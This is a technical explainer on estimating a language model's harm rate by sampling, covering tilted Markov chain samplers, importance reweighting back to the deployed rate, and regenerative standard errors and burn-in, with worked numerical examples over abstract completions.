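# Estimating harm rates from Markov chain samples of a language model: regenerative standard errors and total-variation burn-in bounds

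## What is a harm rate, and why would anyone sample text with a Markov chain?

Given a prompt, a language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one according to those probabilities, and appends it to the text. It stops when it draws the marker that ends the text, and the finished text is called a completion. Because the draws are random, a model can answer the same prompt harmlessly a thousand times and harmfully the next time. The harm rate, written h, is the probability that a completion drawn from the deployed model is harmful, either for one fixed prompt or for prompts drawn from a fixed distribution.

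Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a family of methods for estimating averages, including probabilities such as h, which are averages of zeros and ones. An MCMC run is a long sequence of samples, each made by altering the one before. Statisticians use it mostly for Bayesian inference, where they often have a formula for a complicated distribution but no direct way to draw from it. Neighbouring samples resemble each other and the early ones depend on the starting point, so the textbook error bar for independent samples does not apply. Regenerative simulation is one proposed solution. It identifies random moments at which the sequence starts afresh and cuts the sequence there into independent pieces. Whether this works for text matters only if there is a reason to run a Markov chain over text, and with a language model the reason is not obvious.

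### The judge and the harm score

Let p(x) be the probability that the deployed model produces the completion x, and let H be the set of harmful completions. Then

h = Σ p(x) over all x in H = E_p[1_H(x)],

where 1_H(x) is 1 if x is harmful and 0 otherwise, and E_p is the average under the model distribution p. A judge decides which texts belong to H. It may be a classifier, another language model or a person, and many judges give a graded harm score φ(x) between 0 and 1. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use a judge that returns 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and count a completion as harmful from 0.75 upwards.

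To keep the arithmetic small, suppose a model has only four possible answers to some dangerous question.

| Completion | p(x) | φ(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.900 | 0 |
| Vague answer | 0.070 | 0.25 |
| Partial instructions | 0.029 | 0.5 |
| Full instructions | 0.001 | 1 |

Only the full instructions clear the threshold, so h = 0.001. The average harm score is a different quantity, equal to 0.033. The harm rate depends on the model's settings as well as the model. Changing the temperature, a parameter that sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities, changes p and may change h.

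Harm rates for a single prompt are often small but not zero. Angell and colleagues took 313 dangerous queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety training), and drew 10,000 completions per query from each of five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always took its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully. Over 10,000 random draws, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding figures were 1.6% and 63.9%. These percentages are shares of queries, not harm rates, because a query counts if even one of its 10,000 completions is harmful. But they show that a single answer reveals little about a query's harm rate. Even a small rate matters at high volume. At a harm rate of one in a million, a service that handles a million such queries a day will produce one harmful output a day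 on average.

### Direct sampling already gives independent draws

The probability of a completion is the product of its next-token probabilities, p(x) = p(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁) p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. As Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, point out, drawing tokens one at a time from these conditional probabilities therefore draws the whole text exactly from p. Run the model n times with fresh random numbers and the result is n independent completions. If K of them are harmful, K/n estimates h, and its standard error is the binomial one:

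√(h(1 − h)/n).

There is no burn-in, because every completion, including the first, is an exact draw from p. The same holds for a distribution of prompts, provided each run starts by drawing a new prompt.

For small h, the relative standard error is close to 1/√(nh), where nh is the expected number of harms. If h = 0.00001, ten million completions give about 100 harms and a relative standard error of 10%. Reducing that error to 1% takes a billion completions.

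Whether this is too expensive depends on who is paying. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) drew 4.2 million completions of 100 tokens each from TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories. Their main results required on the order of a billion tokens, which they estimate is about one second of the worldwide processing that Google reports for its Gemini models. A large developer can evidently afford a lot of brute-force sampling. An outside evaluator who pays for every token, and for a judge's verdict on every completion, can afford far fewer samples.

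If the harm rate h is far below 1/n, the average over n direct samples is almost always zero. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that this average cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) call direct sampling highly inefficient for rare but severe failures in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*.

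### Targets that token-by-token sampling cannot reach

A chain becomes attractive when the distribution of interest is something other than p. Call it the target distribution, π. For rare harms the natural choice is a tilted distribution,

π(x) = p(x) exp(βφ(x)) / Z,

where β is the tilt strength and Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 5, the full instructions in the table gain a factor of e⁵, about 148, while the refusal gains nothing. After division by Z, the four completions have probabilities of 54.7%, 14.8%, 21.5% and 9.0%. One sample in eleven is now harmful, instead of one in a thousand.

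There is no simple way to sample from π token by token, because the right probability for the first token depends on the harm scores of every completion that might follow it. He, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* that the same difficulty affects a class of targets, including products of two models' distributions and powers of a single model's distribution.

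The power, or sharpened, distribution is proportional to p(x)^α with α > 1. Karan and Du use it to improve a model's reasoning, on the theory that the model's more probable solutions are better. Lowering the temperature has a different effect because it sharpens each token's distribution separately. For example, a model might begin with token a 40% of the time and then have one possible continuation, and begin with b 60% of the time and then have three, each with an overall probability of 20%. For α = 2, the power distribution gives a the weight 0.4² = 0.16 and b the weight 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it favours a. At the corresponding temperature of 1/2, the weights are 0.4² = 0.16 for a and 0.6² = 0.36 for b, so b is favoured.

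Markov chains are also used to sample texts that must satisfy a constraint, such as the formal grammar a software tester may need them to obey. Drawing completions and discarding the invalid ones preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid texts, but it can leave very few samples. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test files for the SQLite database engine, and only 2 of 500 samples were valid. Blocking invalid tokens as the model writes makes every sample valid but distorts their relative probabilities. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues run a Markov chain over valid texts to undo this distortion.

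Some models do not write from left to right. A masked language model such as BERT predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Hiding and redrawing one word at a time would be a valid way to sample sentences if these predictions all fit one joint distribution, but Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) show in *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings* that they may not. In their two-word example, the predictions for the first word match the second 99% of the time, while the predictions for the second word are a coin flip whatever the first word is. These predictions conflict, because if the second word were independent of the first, knowing it would not help predict the first. Goyal and colleagues therefore define a score for whole sentences and use the word predictions only to suggest changes, which a separate test accepts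 or rejects. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) applies a sampler of this kind to diffusion language models, which also do not write from left to right.

Finally, the chain may sample prompts. Wu and Hilton study small models that always output their most probable token, so all the randomness lies in the input. They run a chain over inputs, with a target distribution that favours inputs on which the model is closer to outputting a chosen token. They then reweight the samples to estimate the token's probability under the original input distribution. The chosen tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

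### How a chain finds its target

A Markov chain is a random sequence X₀, X₁, X₂, … in which the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state. For text, each state is a whole completion, and P(x, y) is the probability of going from x to y in one step. A distribution π is stationary for the chain if a state drawn from π still has distribution π one step later. If the chain can also reach every text that has positive probability under π, and does not cycle through texts at fixed intervals, then the distribution of X_n approaches π from any starting text, and averages along the run converge to averages under π.

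The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm builds such a chain for almost any target. From the current state x, draw a candidate y from a proposal distribution q(x, y). Accept it, so that y becomes the next state, with probability

min(1, π(y) q(y, x) / (π(x) q(x, y))),

and otherwise stay at x for another step. Roberts and Rosenthal (2004), in *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms*, give the short proof that this works. The long-run flow from x to a different state y is π(x) q(x, y) times the acceptance probability, which multiplies out to the smaller of π(x) q(x, y) and π(y) q(y, x). Swapping x and y leaves that expression unchanged, so the flow from x to y equals the flow from y to x and π stays put. Only the ratio π(y)/π(x) enters the rule, so the constant Z, which nobody can compute for a distribution over all texts, drops out.

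### Suffix resampling

With a language model there is a convenient proposal: keep the start of the current text and let the model rewrite the rest. Suppose every completion has the same length L. Choose a cut position c uniformly from 0 to L − 1, keep the first c tokens of x, and let the model continue from there to produce y. The probability of proposing y with this cut is

(1/L) p(y after c | x up to c),

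and the probability of the reverse proposal is (1/L) p(x after c | x up to c), since x and y share their first c tokens. The ratio of the two targets is

π(y)/π(x) = exp(β(φ(y) − φ(x))) × p(y)/p(x).

Because the shared start contributes equally to p(y) and p(x), the fraction p(y)/p(x) equals p(y after c | x up to c) / p(x after c | x up to c). The ratio of proposal probabilities is exactly the inverse of this fraction. Everything that involves the model cancels, and the chain accepts y with probability

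min(1, exp(β(φ(y) − φ(x)))).

This balances the flows for each cut position separately, so the balance holds even if several cuts lead from x to the same y. A candidate with an equal or higher harm score is always accepted. With β = 5, a move from the full instructions to the vague answer is accepted with probability exp(−3.75), or about 2.3%.

When the texts differ in length, as they usually do, the chance of picking a given cut is 1/|x| for the move from x to y and 1/|y| for the reverse move, where |x| is the number of tokens in x, including the end marker. The exponential is then multiplied by |x|/|y|, so a candidate twice as long as the current text, with the same harm score, is accepted half the time. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, use this rule to steer a model towards texts that a reward model prefers. Dorman and colleagues derive it for rare-event estimation under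 the name transition path sampling, a term from chemical physics. Faria and Smith use β for a temperature, which is the inverse of the tilt strength β used here, and Dorman and colleagues write −λ for the tilt strength.

Because of this cancellation, the sampler needs the model's text and the judge's score but none of the model's internal probabilities. It could therefore in principle run on a closed model through an interface that lets the user supply the beginning of the answer. A step also takes less computation than a fresh completion. With completions of 100 tokens, Dorman and colleagues generated about 50 tokens per step.

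A cut at c = 0 keeps nothing, so the move is a full restart. In their derivation, Dorman and colleagues draw c from 1 upwards and note that the first token then never changes. A chain built that way cannot reach completions that begin with a different token, so it cannot have the full tilted distribution as its long-run limit from every start. Karan and Du rely on the occasional restart because it gives the chain a positive chance of moving between any two texts.

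### Converting back to the deployed rate

The fraction of harmful texts along such a chain estimates the harm rate under π, not the deployed rate h. In the four-completion example, the rate under π is 9.0%, while h is 0.1%. A user could make the rate under π almost anything between 0 and 100% by choosing β, so it would be a mistake to report it as the model's harm rate.

Recovering h means undoing the tilt. Since p(x) = Z π(x) exp(−βφ(x)),

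h = Z E_π[1_H(x) exp(−βφ(x))].

Summing p(x) over all texts gives 1 = Z E_π[exp(−βφ(x))]. Dividing the first equation by the second removes the unknown Z:

h = E_π[1_H exp(−βφ)] / E_π[exp(−βφ)].

In practice the user replaces both expectations with averages along the chain. In the example, the numerator is 0.0902 × e⁻⁵ = 0.000608, the denominator is 0.608, and the ratio is 0.001, as it should be. The method is a form of importance sampling, which also works without a Markov chain. The score φ that steers the chain need not come from the judge that defines H, so a classifier that needs little compute can supply φ while a more careful judge decides 1_H.

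Tilting too strongly makes the estimate unreliable. When β is 20 in the example, nearly every sample is harmful. Refusals make up about two in a million of the tilted distribution, yet they account for 90% of the denominator. A chain of ordinary length would contain no refusals, so its estimate of h would be far too high. Dorman and colleagues address this by combining chains at many tilt strengths with 200,000 completions sampled directly from the model.

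Reweighting also requires π to give nonzero probability to every text that p can produce. For example, a chain confined to harmful texts could supply any number of harmful examples but would give no information about how often harm occurs.

### Burn-in and Monte Carlo error

A chain converges to its target only in the long run, and real runs are finite. The usual measure of how far it still has to go is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event A:

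‖μ − ν‖ = max over A of |μ(A) − ν(A)|.

Roberts and Rosenthal show that the total variation distance also caps the difference between the two distributions' averages of any function with values between 0 and 1. So if the state after B steps is within 0.01 of π in total variation, the probability that this state is harmful is within one percentage point of the harmful share under π. Burn-in is the number of steps the chain needs to come within a stated distance of its target. Users commonly try to discard that many steps and average over the rest, but few know the number. Dorman and colleagues drop the first 10% of each chain as a rule of thumb and also use a convergence diagnostic.

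The other source of error is chance, which remains even if the chain starts exactly in its target. For an average of n values f(X₁), …, f(X_n), the Monte Carlo standard error is σ/√n, where

σ² = Var_π(f(X₁)) + 2 Σ Cov_π(f(X₁), f(X₁₊ₖ)), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

The covariances are zero for independent draws, and with f = 1_H the formula reduces to the binomial one. The covariances are likely to be positive for a chain that changes only the tail of a text at each step. If the correlation between values k steps apart is 0.9ᵏ, then σ² is 19 times the variance of a single value, and estimating the mean to the same precision takes 19 times as many samples as with independent draws.

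Flegal, Haran and Jones (2008), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, show both problems in a small statistical example where the true answer is 2. A thousand steps from a sensible starting point gave 2.003, with an estimated standard error of 0.055. A thousand steps from a distant one gave 13.06, with a standard error of 11.01. The large standard error in the second run is at least a warning, and Flegal and colleagues argue that nobody should trust an estimate reported without a standard error. They found 39 papers using MCMC in the 2006 issues of three leading statistics journals, and only three directly addressed the Monte Carlo error. But a chain stuck among similar texts can still give a wrong estimate with a small standard error.

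Anyone who samples text this way must therefore work out how large the error of the average is and how long the burn-in should be, questions that direct sampling doesn't raise in this form. Hobert and Jones (2001), in *Honest Exploration of Intractable Probability Distributions via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, observed that most users did not seek exact answers, because rigorous ones required a detailed study of each chain's convergence. Chen and Botev, in *Regenerative Simulation for the Bayesian Lasso* (2018), proposed estimating both the error and the burn-in from the chain's regenerations.

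## How does regeneration cut one long chain into independent pieces?

A Markov chain regenerates at a random time if its state at that time is a fresh draw from a fixed distribution ν. *A data-dependent DKW inequality for regenerative Markov chains* (Jerison, 2026) requires this draw to be independent of the earlier states and of the regeneration time. The stretch from one regeneration to the step before the next is called a tour, and M is its length in steps. Tours are independent and identically distributed, so statistical methods for independent samples apply to them, though not to single states.

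### Chains that keep returning to one state

The easy case is a chain that keeps returning to one state. What happens after each visit depends only on that state, so each return starts a new tour that is independent of the earlier ones. Calvin, Glynn and Nakayama explain in *The Semi-Regenerative Method of Simulation Output Analysis* that Crane and Iglehart's 1975 regenerative method uses such tours to build confidence intervals for long-run averages.

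A language model that writes one document after another can be a chain of this kind. For example, a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been further trained to follow instructions, can start with an empty context, write until it draws the end-of-text token, and then start again with an empty context. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) samples base models this way, starting from an empty string, and treats the output as a direct sample from the distribution learned in pretraining. If the state is the text of the current document so far, each step adds one token, and the end-of-text token returns the chain to the empty text. A tour is then one document, and M is the number of tokens in it.

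Over a long stream, the number of harmful passages the model writes per million tokens is the average number of harmful passages per document divided by the average number of tokens per document, times a million. Suppose nine documents in ten are 100 tokens long and harmless, while the tenth is 9,100 tokens long and contains 0.05 harmful passages on average. The average document then has 1,000 tokens and 0.005 harmful passages, which makes 5 per million tokens. Averaging the documents' own rates gives 0.55 per million, which is too low because it counts a short document as much as a long one. Neither number is the harm rate h, which counts completions rather than tokens.

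The end-of-text token starts an independent tour only if the earlier documents no longer influence the model. A sampler can ensure this by clearing the context. Masking can have the same effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training set-up in which a single end-of-text token separates neighbouring documents and each token attends only to tokens in its own document. If the sampler leaves old documents visible, the next one may pick up their subject or style, and the tours are no longer independent.

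Documents also have to end, because a model that repeats itself forever never finishes its tour. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) tested how four base models continued long texts under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Only Olmo-3 produced any end-of-text tokens, at one of 61 starting points in one format and one of 31 in another. Otherwise it fell into loops. The paper reports no such loops when the models sampled at random.

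### Splitting: an artificial state to return to

The documents in the document stream are already independent draws, so regeneration adds little there. The chains that need it rarely have a state they return to often. If the states are vectors of real numbers, as in most Bayesian problems, a chain will typically never return to exactly the same one. Texts can recur, and *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence* (2026) notes that any single state can in principle serve as the regeneration point when the states are countable and the chain can get from each to every other. But the average gap between visits to a text x is 1/π(x) steps, so a text with probability 10⁻⁴⁰ appears on average once every 10⁴⁰ steps. *Fixed-Width Output Analysis for Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Jones, Haran and colleagues, 2005) therefore advises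 against relying on a fixed return state when the state space is extremely large. A stock refusal that a model repeats word for word might recur often enough to be an exception.

A chain can regenerate without returning to the same state if different states overlap in where they lead next. Nummelin, in *A splitting technique for Harris recurrent Markov chains* (1978), and Athreya and Ney, in *A new approach to the limit theory of recurrent Markov chains* (1978), found this independently, according to *Markov Renewal Theory for Transfer Operators and Point Processes on the Line* (2026).

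The minorization condition makes this precise. It asks for a function s(x) between 0 and 1 and a probability distribution ν such that, for all x and y,

P(x, y) ≥ s(x) ν(y).

The distribution ν must not depend on x, and s must have a positive average under π. The condition lets us write each transition as a mixture:

P(x, y) = s(x) ν(y) + (1 − s(x)) R(x, y),

where R(x, y) = (P(x, y) − s(x) ν(y)) / (1 − s(x)) is the remainder. The minorization condition keeps R from being negative, and R sums to one over y because P and ν do. (Where s(x) = 1 there is no remainder to define.)

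We can therefore take a step from x by first flipping a coin that lands heads with probability s(x). We then draw the next state from ν on heads and from R(x, ·) on tails. The overall probability of reaching y is still P(x, y), so the coin doesn't change the distribution of the chain. The old state x affects the chance of heads, but after heads it has no further influence, because the next state comes from ν whatever x was, and everything later depends on the past only through that next state. Each head therefore starts a new tour.

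The split chain records the coin together with the state, as a pair (X, δ) with δ = 1 for heads. All pairs with δ = 1 lead to the same future distribution, so they act as a single state, which Nummelin called an "atom". Jones and colleagues note that the split chain and the original converge at exactly the same rate. A fixed return state x* is the special case in which s is 1 at x* and 0 elsewhere, and ν is P(x*, ·). Each tour then begins one step after a visit to x*.

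General theory guarantees a minorization condition only for some number of steps k, which may be greater than one. *Gaussian Approximation and Output Analysis for High-Dimensional MCMC* (2024) obtains independent tours when k = 1, but for larger k each tour may depend on its immediate neighbours. *Regeneration and Fixed-Width Analysis of Markov Chain Monte Carlo Algorithms* (2009) observes that papers often overlook this, and gives a five-state counterexample. The chain moves from a to b or c with equal probability. From b it stays or moves to d, and from c it stays or moves to e, again with equal probabilities. From d and e it always returns to a. Over four steps, every state satisfies the condition with s = 1/8 and a ν that puts half its probability on d and half on e. But only b leads to d and only c leads to e, so the first state of a tour identifies the last state of the tour before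 it, and the two tours are dependent.

### Flipping the coin afterwards

Drawing from R is often hard. Mykland, Tierney and Yu (1995) avoided it by changing the order: run the sampler as usual, look at the step from x to y that it took, and only then flip a coin for whether that step was a regeneration. By Bayes' rule, the coin must land heads with probability

r(x, y) = s(x) ν(y) / P(x, y).

The numerator is the probability of heads followed by y, and the denominator is the total probability of y. Hobert, Jones and colleagues (2001) trace the formula to Nummelin's 1984 work in *On the Applicability of Regenerative Simulation in Markov Chain Monte Carlo*.

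The sampler's code does not have to change, and the user can flip all the coins after the run from the stored states. The method needs a minorization condition worked out in advance and the value of r at each step. To begin with a complete tour, the user can draw the first state from ν. Jerison suggests the simpler approach of running the chain until its first regeneration and discarding everything before it.

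For one common sampler, Mykland and colleagues found a formula that needs very little knowledge of the target. Suppose the Metropolis–Hastings proposal ignores the current state, so that every candidate y comes from the same distribution q. With a language model, this could be a chain that makes only full restarts. Define the weight w(x) = π(x)/q(x). The acceptance probability becomes min(1, w(y)/w(x)), so the probability of an accepted move from x to y is

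q(y) min(1, w(y)/w(x)).

To get a minorization condition, this must be at least a function of x times a function of y. Choose any constant c > 0. Then

min(1, w(y)/w(x)) ≥ min(1, c/w(x)) × min(1, w(y)/c),

because the right-hand side is never more than 1 and never more than the product of c/w(x) and w(y)/c, which is w(y)/w(x). Let K be the sum of q(y) min(1, w(y)/c) over all y. The condition holds with

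s(x) = K min(1, c/w(x)) and ν(y) = q(y) min(1, w(y)/c) / K.

When these go into the formula for r, both K and q(y) cancel. An accepted move from x to y is a regeneration with probability

r = min(1, c/w(x)) × min(1, w(y)/c) / min(1, w(y)/w(x)).

If both weights exceed c, this simplifies to c / min(w(x), w(y)). If both are below c, it is max(w(x), w(y)) / c. Otherwise it is 1. After a rejection the regeneration probability is zero, as *Perfect simulation using atomic regeneration with application to Sequential Monte Carlo* (2014) points out for samplers that accept or reject candidates. In a small state space the candidate may equal the current state, but this still counts as an accepted move, so it can be a regeneration.

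We don't need to know the constants that make π and q sum to one, because multiplying every weight by 10 changes nothing if c is also multiplied by 10. We can draw a starting state from ν by drawing y from q and keeping it with probability min(1, w(y)/c), repeating until a draw is kept.

### A worked example with three texts

Suppose a model answers a dangerous question with a refusal, a vague answer or full instructions, which have harm scores φ of 0, 0.5 and 1. The target is the tilted distribution with β = log 4, or about 1.39. Each text has weight exp(βφ) up to a constant, so the weights are 1, 2 and 4. Setting c = 3 gives K = 0.5.

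| | Refusal | Vague answer | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal q (the model) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Weight w | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Target π | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| s | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| ν | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

When the chain is at the refusal, it accepts every candidate, so the next-state probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Half of the time, this step is a draw from ν, which contributes 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 to those probabilities. The other half contributes the remaining 0.4, 0.1 and 0.

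Here is a possible run of ten steps, starting from a vague answer drawn from ν. The fifth column gives the probability r, and the last gives the result of the coin flip.

| Step | Candidate | Accepted? | New state | r | Regeneration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal | Yes | Refusal | 2/3 | No |
| 2 | Refusal | Yes | Refusal | 1/3 | Yes |
| 3 | Full | Yes | Full | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | Refusal | No | Full | 0 | No |
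| 5 | Refusal | No | Full | 0 | No |
| 6 | Vague | Yes | Vague | 1 | Yes |
| 7 | Refusal | No | Vague | 0 | No |
| 8 | Vague | Yes | Vague | 2/3 | Yes |
| 9 | Refusal | Yes | Refusal | 2/3 | No |
| 10 | Vague | Yes | Vague | 2/3 | Yes |

The regenerations at steps 2, 3, 6, 8 and 10 cut the run into five complete tours: (vague, refusal), (refusal), (full, full, full), (vague, vague) and (vague, refusal). Their lengths are 2, 1, 3, 2 and 2. The vague answer at step 10 starts a sixth tour.

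### From tours back to averages

Let F be the sum of f over the states of one tour. The ratio identity is

E_π[f] = E[F] / E[M].

After n complete tours, the average of f along the chain is (F₁ + … + Fₙ)/(M₁ + … + Mₙ), which converges to E_π[f] as n grows. Dividing the numerator and denominator by n turns each into an average of independent draws, so by the law of large numbers they converge to E[F] and E[M]. Therefore E_π[f] = E[F]/E[M].

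The argument works only if the average tour length is finite. Hobert and colleagues, who use the same argument, show that this average is E[M] = 1/E_π[s], which is finite whenever s has a positive average under π. In the example, s averages 0.46875, so the average tour is 2.13 steps long. A tour contains full instructions 0.533 times on average, and 0.533/2.13 is 0.25, the target probability of full instructions. In the ten-step run, 3 of the 10 states are full instructions, so the estimate is 0.3. Averaging the share of full instructions within each of the five tours would give 0.2, which is the same mistake as averaging the rates of documents.

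To recover the deployed harm rate h, apply the identity to the numerator and the denominator of the reweighting formula. E[M] cancels, which leaves

h = E[sum of 1_H/w over a tour] / E[sum of 1/w over a tour].

The ten states above give 0.75/5.75, or about 0.13, while the true value is 0.1. Ten steps are too few for the difference to be meaningful. The tours also give independent pairs (F, M), and we can compute a standard error from their spread.

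### More regenerations do not speed up the chain

With c = 1 instead of 3, the chain in the example regenerates more often, and the average tour shrinks from 2.13 steps to 1.6. For the same ten steps, the new formula gives six regenerations on average instead of five. But the states are the same, so the estimate is still 0.3, with the same error.

Henderson and Glynn explain in *Derandomizing Variance Estimators* (1999) that where the tours begin and end affects the estimated variance of the average but not the estimated average itself. Two analysts who flip their own coins for the same run can therefore report the same average with different standard errors. Henderson and Glynn remove this extra noise by averaging over the coin flips, which makes the variance estimate more precise.

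Andradóttir, Calvin and Glynn, in *Increasing the Frequency of Regeneration for Markov Processes*, compare two ways of cutting a chain with finitely many states. One cuts only when the chain visits a chosen state x*. The other uses splitting with ν = P(x*, ·), which keeps all of those regenerations and adds more at other states with transition probabilities similar to those of x*. The true variance σ² is the same under both, but splitting estimates it more precisely. They expect the largest benefit when the chain has many states, visits none of them very often, and many of them have similar transition probabilities.

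Shorter tours do not always give a more precise variance estimate, though. *A Joint Central Limit Theorem for the Sample Mean and Regenerative Variance Estimator* (Glynn and Iglehart, 1987) includes numerical examples in which the return state with the shortest average tour does not give the most precise estimate. Calvin and colleagues note that discarding some of the regenerations in a sequence can never make the estimate more precise, but this does not cover comparisons between two unrelated sets of regenerations. Choosing between c = 1 and c = 3 is such a comparison, since lowering c makes some moves more likely to regenerate and others less. For example, the move from full instructions to a vague answer at step 6 is certain to regenerate when c is 3, but has a probability of 1/2 when c is 1.

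Getting a better estimate of the average itself requires a different or longer simulation. Calvin and colleagues, for instance, start many short runs from each of several chosen states and decide how many to start from each. In their 12-state model of a machine's breakdowns and repairs, the most efficient version used three starting states.

Frequent regenerations don't prove fast convergence either. Jerison points out that a chain can regenerate often even if it is periodic, meaning that it cycles through its states at fixed intervals. For example, a stream of documents that are each exactly 100 tokens long regenerates every 100 steps, but the position within the document is always predictable from the step number, so the distribution of the state never converges. Long-run averages are still correct because they cover every position equally.

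Jerison also describes a chain that very rarely crosses between two regions, each with about half the target probability. If ν lies in one region, the chain may regenerate there thousands of times in short tours before it crosses over. The tour in which it crosses can be extremely long. A user who has seen K tours, all short, can infer that the frequency of long ones is at most a constant times 1/K, but cannot infer how long they are. Refusals and compliant answers could form two such regions, and a run that had visited only refusals would contain no sign of the harmful half of its target.

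## How is the regenerative standard error computed, and when can it be trusted?

The standard error comes from the spread of the tours. Let F_r be the sum of f over tour r, M_r the length of that tour, and q the average of f over all the steps. If f is the harm indicator 1_H, then F_r is the number of harmful texts in the tour and q estimates the harmful share under π. Write θ for the true value E_π[f]. The error of the estimate is

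q − θ = Σ (F_r − θM_r) / Σ M_r,

with both sums over all complete tours. By the ratio identity, each F_r − θM_r has mean zero. The tours are independent, so the variance of the numerator is the number of tours times the variance of one term. Replacing the unknown θ with q gives something a user can compute:

standard error = √(Σ (F_r − qM_r)²) / Σ M_r.

With n = Σ M_r steps in total, this equals σ̂/√n, where

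σ̂² = Σ (F_r − qM_r)² / Σ M_r

estimates the variance constant σ², including all the covariances between steps. Chen and Botev use this form in *Regenerative Simulation for the Bayesian Lasso*. Hobert and colleagues scale by the number of tours instead of the number of steps, which leads to the same standard error.

### Eight tours

Suppose a chain over texts has produced eight complete tours, with 40 texts in all, of which 10 are harmful. Then q = 0.25.

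| Tour | Length M | Harmful texts F | qM | F − qM | (F − qM)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.2500 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 2.25 | 2.75 | 7.5625 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.0000 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 2.00 | −2.00 | 4.0000 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 5.0625 |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | 1.50 | −1.50 | 2.2500 |
| Total | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20.25 |

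The standard error is √20.25/40 = 4.5/40, or about 0.11. The binomial formula for 40 independent draws would give 0.068, which is too small because harmful texts come in clusters. The variance constant is 20.25/40 = 0.506, which is 2.7 times the value of 0.1875 for independent draws, so these 40 steps estimate the harm rate about as precisely as 15 independent draws would.

Tours 2 and 7 contribute 62% of the sum of squares. Tour 5 contains no harm but adds 4, because eight harmless texts in a row also differ from the average. With only eight tours, the standard error is itself a rough estimate. The eight squares average 2.53 with a standard error of 0.98, so the variance constant is uncertain by about 40%.

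Expanding the square gives ΣF² − 2qΣFM + q²ΣM², which here is 42 − 38 + 16.25, so a user can keep five running totals instead of storing the texts.

For the deployed harm rate h, the reweighted tour sums A_r (of 1_H/w) and B_r (of 1/w) replace F_r and M_r. The standard error of ĥ = ΣA_r/ΣB_r is then √(Σ(A_r − ĥB_r)²)/ΣB_r. The ten-step run over three texts had five tours and gave ĥ = 0.13 with a standard error of 0.13, so it is compatible with almost any small harm rate.

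### What strong consistency adds

The regenerative variance estimator is strongly consistent if E[F²] and E[M²] are finite, meaning that it converges to the true σ² with probability one as the run grows. This follows from applying the law of large numbers to the squares in the numerator and the lengths in the denominator.

Convergence with probability one matters most when the stopping time depends on the results. Jones and colleagues study the rule "stop as soon as the confidence interval is narrower than a chosen width". This rule requires checking σ̂ repeatedly, so the run is prone to stop when σ̂ happens to be too small. If σ̂ converges with probability one, large underestimates eventually stop occurring. Glynn and Whitt proved in 1992 that, given this convergence and a somewhat stronger form of the central limit theorem, the interval's coverage approaches its stated level as the chosen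 width shrinks to zero. Jones and colleagues also impose a minimum run length, because σ̂ can still be far too small early in the run.

### From hard conditions to easier ones

E[M²] can be infinite even when the average tour length is finite, if a few tours are enormously long. Whether this happens depends on how fast the chain forgets where it started. Let Pⁿ(x, ·) be the distribution of the state n steps after x. The chain is geometrically ergodic if there are a ρ < 1 and a finite function C(x) with

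‖Pⁿ(x, ·) − π‖ ≤ C(x) ρⁿ

for every n. It is uniformly ergodic if one constant C works for all starting states. If the bound is C(x) n⁻ᵐ instead, the chain is polynomially ergodic of order m, which is a much slower kind of convergence.

By the mid-1990s, Chan and Geyer had proved a central limit theorem for geometrically ergodic chains that holds if E_π|f|^(2+ε) is finite for some ε > 0. As Hobert and colleagues point out, the theorem gave no easily computed, consistent estimate of the variance. *Regeneration in Markov Chain Samplers*, by Mykland, Tierney and Yu, had provided such an estimate, but users first had to verify that E[F²] and E[M²] were finite, which is hard to do directly.

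Hobert and colleagues proved that Chan and Geyer's conditions, together with a one-step minorization condition, guarantee that both moments are finite. Their proof uses the split chain, which converges at the same rate as the original. Geometric convergence implies that, for a chain started in π, the probability of a first tour longer than n steps falls exponentially in n. Real tours start from ν rather than π, but the minorization condition gives π(y) ≥ E_π[s] ν(y) for every y. An average over tours started from ν is therefore at most 1/E_π[s] times the corresponding average started from π. The probability of a long tour thus also falls exponentially when the chain starts from ν, which makes E[M²] finite.

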